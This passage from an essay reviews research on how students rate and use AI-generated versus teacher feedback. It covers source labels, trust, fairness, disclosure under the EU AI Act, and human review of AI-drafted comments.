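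Students can also be right not to follow a comment. Yu cites research by Bai and Hu on Pigai, an older Chinese program for marking English essays. They found that about 59 percent of its grammar suggestions were correct, but only 22 percent of its suggestions about word combinations. A student who followed every suggestion would have added many mistakes. If an AI label makes students check comments more carefully, they could accept fewer suggestions and still improve their essays. Researchers can therefore learn from a count of accepted suggestions only if they know which ones were good.

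The way a task presents feedback can greatly affect uptake. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared three ways of offering students AI feedback. Its estimates imply that uptake was roughly 26 percent when the comments were part of the steps students worked through, 14 percent when students received them as fixed text, and 0.1 percent when students had to ask the AI for help. The study did not vary the label, but it suggests why experiments that show students the comments and ask for a revision may find little effect of the label. Students who distrust AI might use it much less when they can choose whether to ask for its comments.

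A modest drop in ratings would in any case be hard to trace in students' essays. Suppose that an AI label lowers usefulness ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the whole correlation of 0.24 exists because students who find comments useful write better revisions. The label would then lower essay scores by

$$0.3 \times 0.24 \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, or about one point out of 100 in Liu and Shi's study. Detecting a difference that small would take about 3,000 students under each label. The calculation covers only the effect that runs through perceived usefulness, though. A label could also change how much students care about the work, or whether they open the comments at all, without lowering their opinion of the comments.

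## Whether the lower ratings are a mistake, and what teachers should tell students

An AI label may have little effect on students' revisions, but teachers still have to decide how to label the comments they return. They also have to decide whether to try to change students' opinion of AI feedback, which makes sense only if that opinion is wrong.

One view is that the lower ratings are a mistake, because the same comments would improve an essay equally whoever wrote them. On this view, rating comments lower when they are labelled as AI-written is a bias that teaching should reduce. *GenAI or Teacher?* takes this position and recommends teaching students about AI and about feedback, so that they judge comments on "quality rather than source".

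The other view is that the lower ratings can be reasonable, because who wrote the feedback is evidence of how good it is. Advice to have a tooth out deserves more weight from a dentist than from a neighbour, even if both use the same words. If students have reason to think that an AI is less reliable than their teacher, or that nobody read their essay, they can reasonably take that into account.

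### What a student can infer from a label

Suppose a student forms an impression of some comments by reading them, and also has an expectation of how good comments from that kind of author usually are. A sensible rating lies somewhere between the two:

$$\text{rating} = w \times \text{impression} + (1 - w) \times \text{expectation}$$

Here *w* is how much students can rely on their own reading of a comment. It is close to 1 for a comment about a missing verb and much lower for a judgment of the whole argument. In an invented example, a student's own impression of the comments is 8 out of 10, and the student expects a teacher's comments to deserve 7 on average and an AI's 6. If the comments are easy to check (*w* = 0.9), the student rates them 7.9 with the teacher's name and 7.8 with the AI label. If they are hard to check (*w* = 0.3), the student rates them 7.3 and 6.6.

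A student who expects AI feedback to be worse than a teacher's can rate identical comments differently without being prejudiced. But the lower rating is justified only if that expectation is accurate. If AI and teachers write equally good comments on average, the whole gap in ratings is a mistake, even for comments that no student could check.

Nazaretsky and colleagues compared 979 feedback messages and found AI and human feedback to be of similar quality, so students in the courses studied had little reason to expect worse comments from the AI. Glessmer (2026) explains in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2025)* that the rubric covered how well a message described the current state of the work, what it suggested doing next, whether it helped students plan and monitor their own learning, and whether it included praise. The rubric also flagged incorrect or ambiguous statements. The AI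 worked from a deliberately generic prompt, of the kind a teaching assistant without training might write.

Students in other studies might have had a reason to rate AI feedback lower. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* reports that programming students' scores improved more after an instructor's feedback than after an AI's, and in Zurich teachers' comments improved students' arguments more than GPT-4's did. But Zhang's statistics students thought the AI's comments were much better than their teaching assistants' before they knew who had written them. How good students should expect AI feedback to be therefore depends on the course, and the label "AI" gives them little help in judging that. It could refer to a general chatbot that wasn't given the assignment or a system with access to the lecture slides and marking criteria. A student who learned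 to distrust AI from an older chatbot in another subject has little reason to rate the current system's feedback lower.

### Trusting AI too little and too much

According to Glessmer, Nazaretsky and colleagues' students could recognise poor feedback when a person had written it, but were less critical of the AI's, which they rated by how credible they thought AI was. This is also a mistake, because students who judge this way will undervalue good AI comments if they distrust AI and miss the faults in bad ones if they trust it.

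Getting students to rate all AI feedback more highly is a poor aim for teaching. Suppose one AI comment deserves a rating of 8 and another deserves 4, and a student gives them 6 and 5. A lesson that persuades the student to trust AI more might add a point to each rating, making them 7 and 6. The student now judges the good comment more accurately but overrates the bad one even more, and is more likely to follow bad advice. A better aim is to help students rate good comments higher and bad comments lower.

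Many students already seem to distinguish between finding AI feedback helpful and trusting it. *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* (Henderson, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) reports the Australian survey of 6,960 students that Yu cites. Everyone in that group already used generative AI for studying (Student Voice AI, *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*), so the finding that half had sought feedback from it does not describe students in general. Of the 3,328 who compared the two sources, 60.1 percent rated AI feedback as somewhat or very trustworthy, compared with 90.5 percent for teachers' feedback. Almost equal shares found the feedback helpful, 83.9 percent for AI and 82.2 percent for teachers (FE News, *AI or Teacher Feedback*), although more students called teachers' feedback "very helpful".

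If 83.9 percent found AI feedback helpful and only 60.1 percent found it trustworthy, at least 23.8 percent found it helpful without trusting it. Those judgments are consistent, because students who wouldn't act on an AI's comment without checking it may still find it helpful.

The survey can't show how much of the 30-point gap in trust comes from the label, because students were thinking of different comments from different sources. Their worries about AI's reliability and its knowledge of their course may have been justified. In *GenAI vs teachers*, Buckingham Shum, who co-wrote the survey paper, and Girdler (2025) repeat the paper's caution that very few of the students would have received AI feedback based on their own course materials, and that such systems could change opinions a good deal. Only about 5 percent of the invited students replied, according to FE News. Students who avoided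 AI feedback because they distrusted it also had none to rate.

### Why usefulness and fairness need different answers

When students rate a comment's usefulness, they judge whether it will improve their work. Who wrote it matters only as a clue to its quality, and that clue adds little once a student has checked the comment against the essay. If students give an easily checked comment a lower rating because an AI wrote it, it is hard to argue that the rating isn't biased.

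Students are right, however, to judge AI-written comments as less genuine. If an LLM wrote "I can see how hard you worked on this", nobody saw how hard the student worked. Zhang's students lowered their ratings of genuineness far more than their ratings of usefulness. A lesson that brought the genuineness ratings back up would make students' view of the comments less accurate.

Fairness lies between these cases because it has more than one meaning. If a fair comment is one that fits the essay, the label makes no difference to how fair it is. But students may also care about how the judgement was reached, and an AI label is relevant to whether anyone read the essay properly, held other students to the same standard and would listen to an objection.

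*When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* (Yildirim-Erbasli, Ilgun Dibek and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychology course in which an application built on ChatGPT wrote essay questions, marked the answers and gave feedback over four quizzes. Between 73 and 77 percent of the students found the feedback helpful, but only 35 percent thought the marking fair, and 92 percent preferred an instructor to mark their work. They had some reason to complain, because the application avoided extreme scores and so was more generous than the instructor to weak answers and stricter with strong ones. It is less clear that students had noticed this pattern, which concerns marks more than comments.

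In a survey of 93 Canadian undergraduates, Yildirim-Erbasli and colleagues found that students particularly liked AI feedback on grammar and organisation but wanted people to evaluate subjective work. They also wanted to know when AI was involved and to be able to ask for a human review. A right to human review would address part of the complaint about fairness, which persuading students that the comments are good would not do.

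In Liu and Shi's study, students who knew that an LLM had written their comments revised as well as students who had an instructor's comments. The philosophers and education researchers who make the recognition argument write, in a 2026 article quoted by Glessmer (2026), that when recognition fails, "even the best feedback becomes noise". Given Liu and Shi's result, this is too strong as a prediction about a single revision.

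The argument is more convincing about what students lose over a longer period. If a student misses having a teacher who knows their work, the complaint isn't a mistake, and only a person's attention will resolve it, not an explanation of how LLMs work. CRADLE's *Feedback and GenAI* (2025), a guide from a research centre at Deakin University in Australia, therefore advises teachers to assume that students will use AI for feedback and to plan points in the course where they get feedback from people.

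### Putting a teacher's name on AI comments

Students would probably give the best ratings to AI-written comments that a teacher had signed as their own, provided they believed the signature, because such comments combine the AI's wording with the teacher's standing. In Tong's call-centre experiment, employees who received AI feedback under a manager's name collected about 6 percent more than those who knew an AI had produced it. A teacher could argue that a small deception is worth it if students learn more.

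But the gain depends on students believing something untrue about how their teacher treats them. The students who gain most are those who care most that a person read their essay, and they have the most reason to feel cheated. Students may also act on the belief, for example by asking the teacher to explain a comment the teacher has never seen, or by taking praise as a sign that the teacher would write them a good reference. Nazaretsky's team found that disclosure lowers ratings of AI feedback, but according to Glessmer (2025), the team still thinks teachers need to be open about using it.

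Students may also not believe a teacher who signs an AI's comments as their own. In Morris and Maes's experiment, nearly half of the people told that a human assistant was commenting on their code didn't believe it, and they did worse than people given an honest AI label, though the label may not have been the cause. Rubin's and Zhao's experiments gave different results on whether suspecting AI involvement makes a reply feel less empathic, but suspicion also does harm that neither measured. A student who discovers that one teacher passed off an AI's comments as their own has reason to doubt the next teacher's comments, even if that teacher wrote them.

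The risk of being found out shouldn't be teachers' main reason for telling students that an AI wrote their feedback, because students are poor at recognising AI comments and because hiding the source, if it is wrong, is wrong whether or not they notice.

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no general rule that teachers must disclose AI feedback, but it does require disclosure in some cases. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This covers a student chatting with a feedback tool, but it does not clearly cover a teacher who copies an LLM's comments into an email. Article 50(4) requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not apply to comments on a student's essay.

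The most relevant provision is Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to inform those people. Annex III counts systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so a university that uses AI to help set marks would normally have to tell its students. It is less certain whether the duty covers suggestions on a draft. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems, so universities need to check which date now applies.

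### Describing what the teacher did

A teacher who worked on the comments with an AI can honestly tell students so, rather than labelling them only "written by AI". Zhang's students trusted a human and an AI together almost as much as a teaching assistant alone. The workplace experiment by Marót and colleagues suggests that how the two divide the work matters. Employees expected to be almost as motivated by a supervisor's feedback that an AI had polished (4.68 out of 7) as by feedback the supervisor had written alone (4.79), but much less motivated by an AI's text sent unchanged (3.66).

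Marót and colleagues found no reliable difference between purely human feedback and human feedback polished by an AI on any of nine reactions, and the polished version did better than pure AI feedback on eight of them. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that polishing has no downside. Ratings of the effect on the relationship fell from 4.69 to 4.22, a drop of about 0.45 standard deviations (the published results imply a standard deviation of about 1.05). With groups of 42 and 50 people, and a stricter threshold because of the number of comparisons, the experiment would usually fail to detect a difference of that size.

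The article is also inconsistent about feedback that an AI drafted and the supervisor approved. Its results section reports no reliable difference from purely human feedback, but its discussion mentions differences in how employees felt about the supervisor. The averages support the discussion, since the relationship rating was about 0.7 standard deviations lower for the approved draft. Although they were only imagining the situation, employees seem to have cared about who wrote the first version as well as whether somebody checked it.

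A field experiment on AI-drafted feedback had more favourable results. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied 11 teaching assistants (TAs) and 88 students in an American university's machine-learning course, where written comments on homework were optional and rare. After a TA graded an answer, a browser extension randomly showed either a draft comment from OpenAI's o4-mini or nothing. The TAs could use, edit or ignore the draft.

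The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, to about a third. Students rated the comments about equally useful with and without drafts (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5; confidence interval for the difference −0.13 to 0.12). Three course experts, who didn't know which comments had started from a draft, compared 105 pairs. They preferred the comment from the draft condition in 65 pairs, mostly because it was more specific, and the other comment in four.

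The students knew that some of their feedback might be AI-assisted, but not which comments. Most of the nine interviewed couldn't tell, and they didn't volunteer that they trusted the feedback less, though all nine wanted a person to stay involved. A general notice like this may therefore be a workable way to disclose AI use. But the notice covered every comment, so any harm it did would have lowered both averages equally, and the experiment had no group without the notice to compare against. The students had also opted in, from a course that usually enrols 130 to 150, so those who most disliked the idea of AI feedback may have stayed out.

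The value of promising students a teacher's review depends on how thorough the review is. Graduate assistants used the AI's draft in 82 percent of the comments they wrote on answers that came with one, and undergraduate assistants in 41 percent. The graduates' comments also stayed closer to the AI's wording. "Reviewed by your teaching assistant" would have been true of both groups, although they did rather different amounts of work. The drafts did not save time, since assistants spent about ten seconds longer per answer when they had one. Glessmer worries that teachers will start by checking carefully and gradually hand over more to the AI without noticing.

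Human review can improve AI feedback. At the University of Michigan, a tool called FeedbackWriter suggested comments on essays, and teaching assistants decided which to keep, edit or discard. In *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*, France (2026) reports that the resulting feedback improved students' revisions in a randomised trial with 354 students. This is a good reason to have assistants review AI comments, but it doesn't show how students would react to different descriptions of the process.

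Nazaretsky and colleagues recommend that the teaching assistant write the comments first, then revise them using an AI's suggestions before returning them. Employees in Marót's study liked a similar arrangement almost as much as purely human feedback. Glessmer objects that teaching assistants are learners too and may misjudge the AI's suggestions just as students do. A bigger problem is that a person has to write the first version, and in Mahinpei's course, assistants who had no AI draft left nearly four in five answers without any comment. Without an AI's draft, many students in large courses would realistically get no feedback.

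Teachers could add a short note, such as "An AI drafted these comments. I read your essay and rewrote the second comment. Come and see me if you disagree with any of them." Students would then know that somebody read their essay and where to take an objection, which the label "written by AI" leaves unclear. Nobody seems to have tested a note like this on students. The note also has to be true, so a teacher who only skimmed the comments should say so.

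### Teaching students to judge the comments

Researchers who regard the lower ratings as a bias usually recommend literacy training, but there is little evidence that it works. Among the 73 students in *GenAI or Teacher?*, those who knew more about AI and feedback rated AI comments more highly. The researchers measured this knowledge but did not teach it, so students who already liked AI may simply have learned more about it. The abstract also doesn't report whether more knowledgeable students lowered their ratings less once they learned the source, which training would have to achieve to reduce bias.

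The experiments that described or explained the LLM to participants, *Embracing LLM Feedback* and Mertens's, didn't test whether people could tell good AI comments from bad ones, so they don't show whether the information made anyone a better judge of AI feedback.

A proper trial would teach a random half of a class to check comments against their own drafts. Everyone would then rate sound and faulty comments, some labelled as a teacher's and some as an AI's. If the training works, the gap between ratings of sound and faulty comments should be wider among trained students than untrained ones, under both labels. If trained students simply rated all the comments labelled as an AI's higher, the training would have failed. Teachers can also use the exercise without running a trial, by handing out a set of AI comments that includes two bad suggestions and asking students to find the two.
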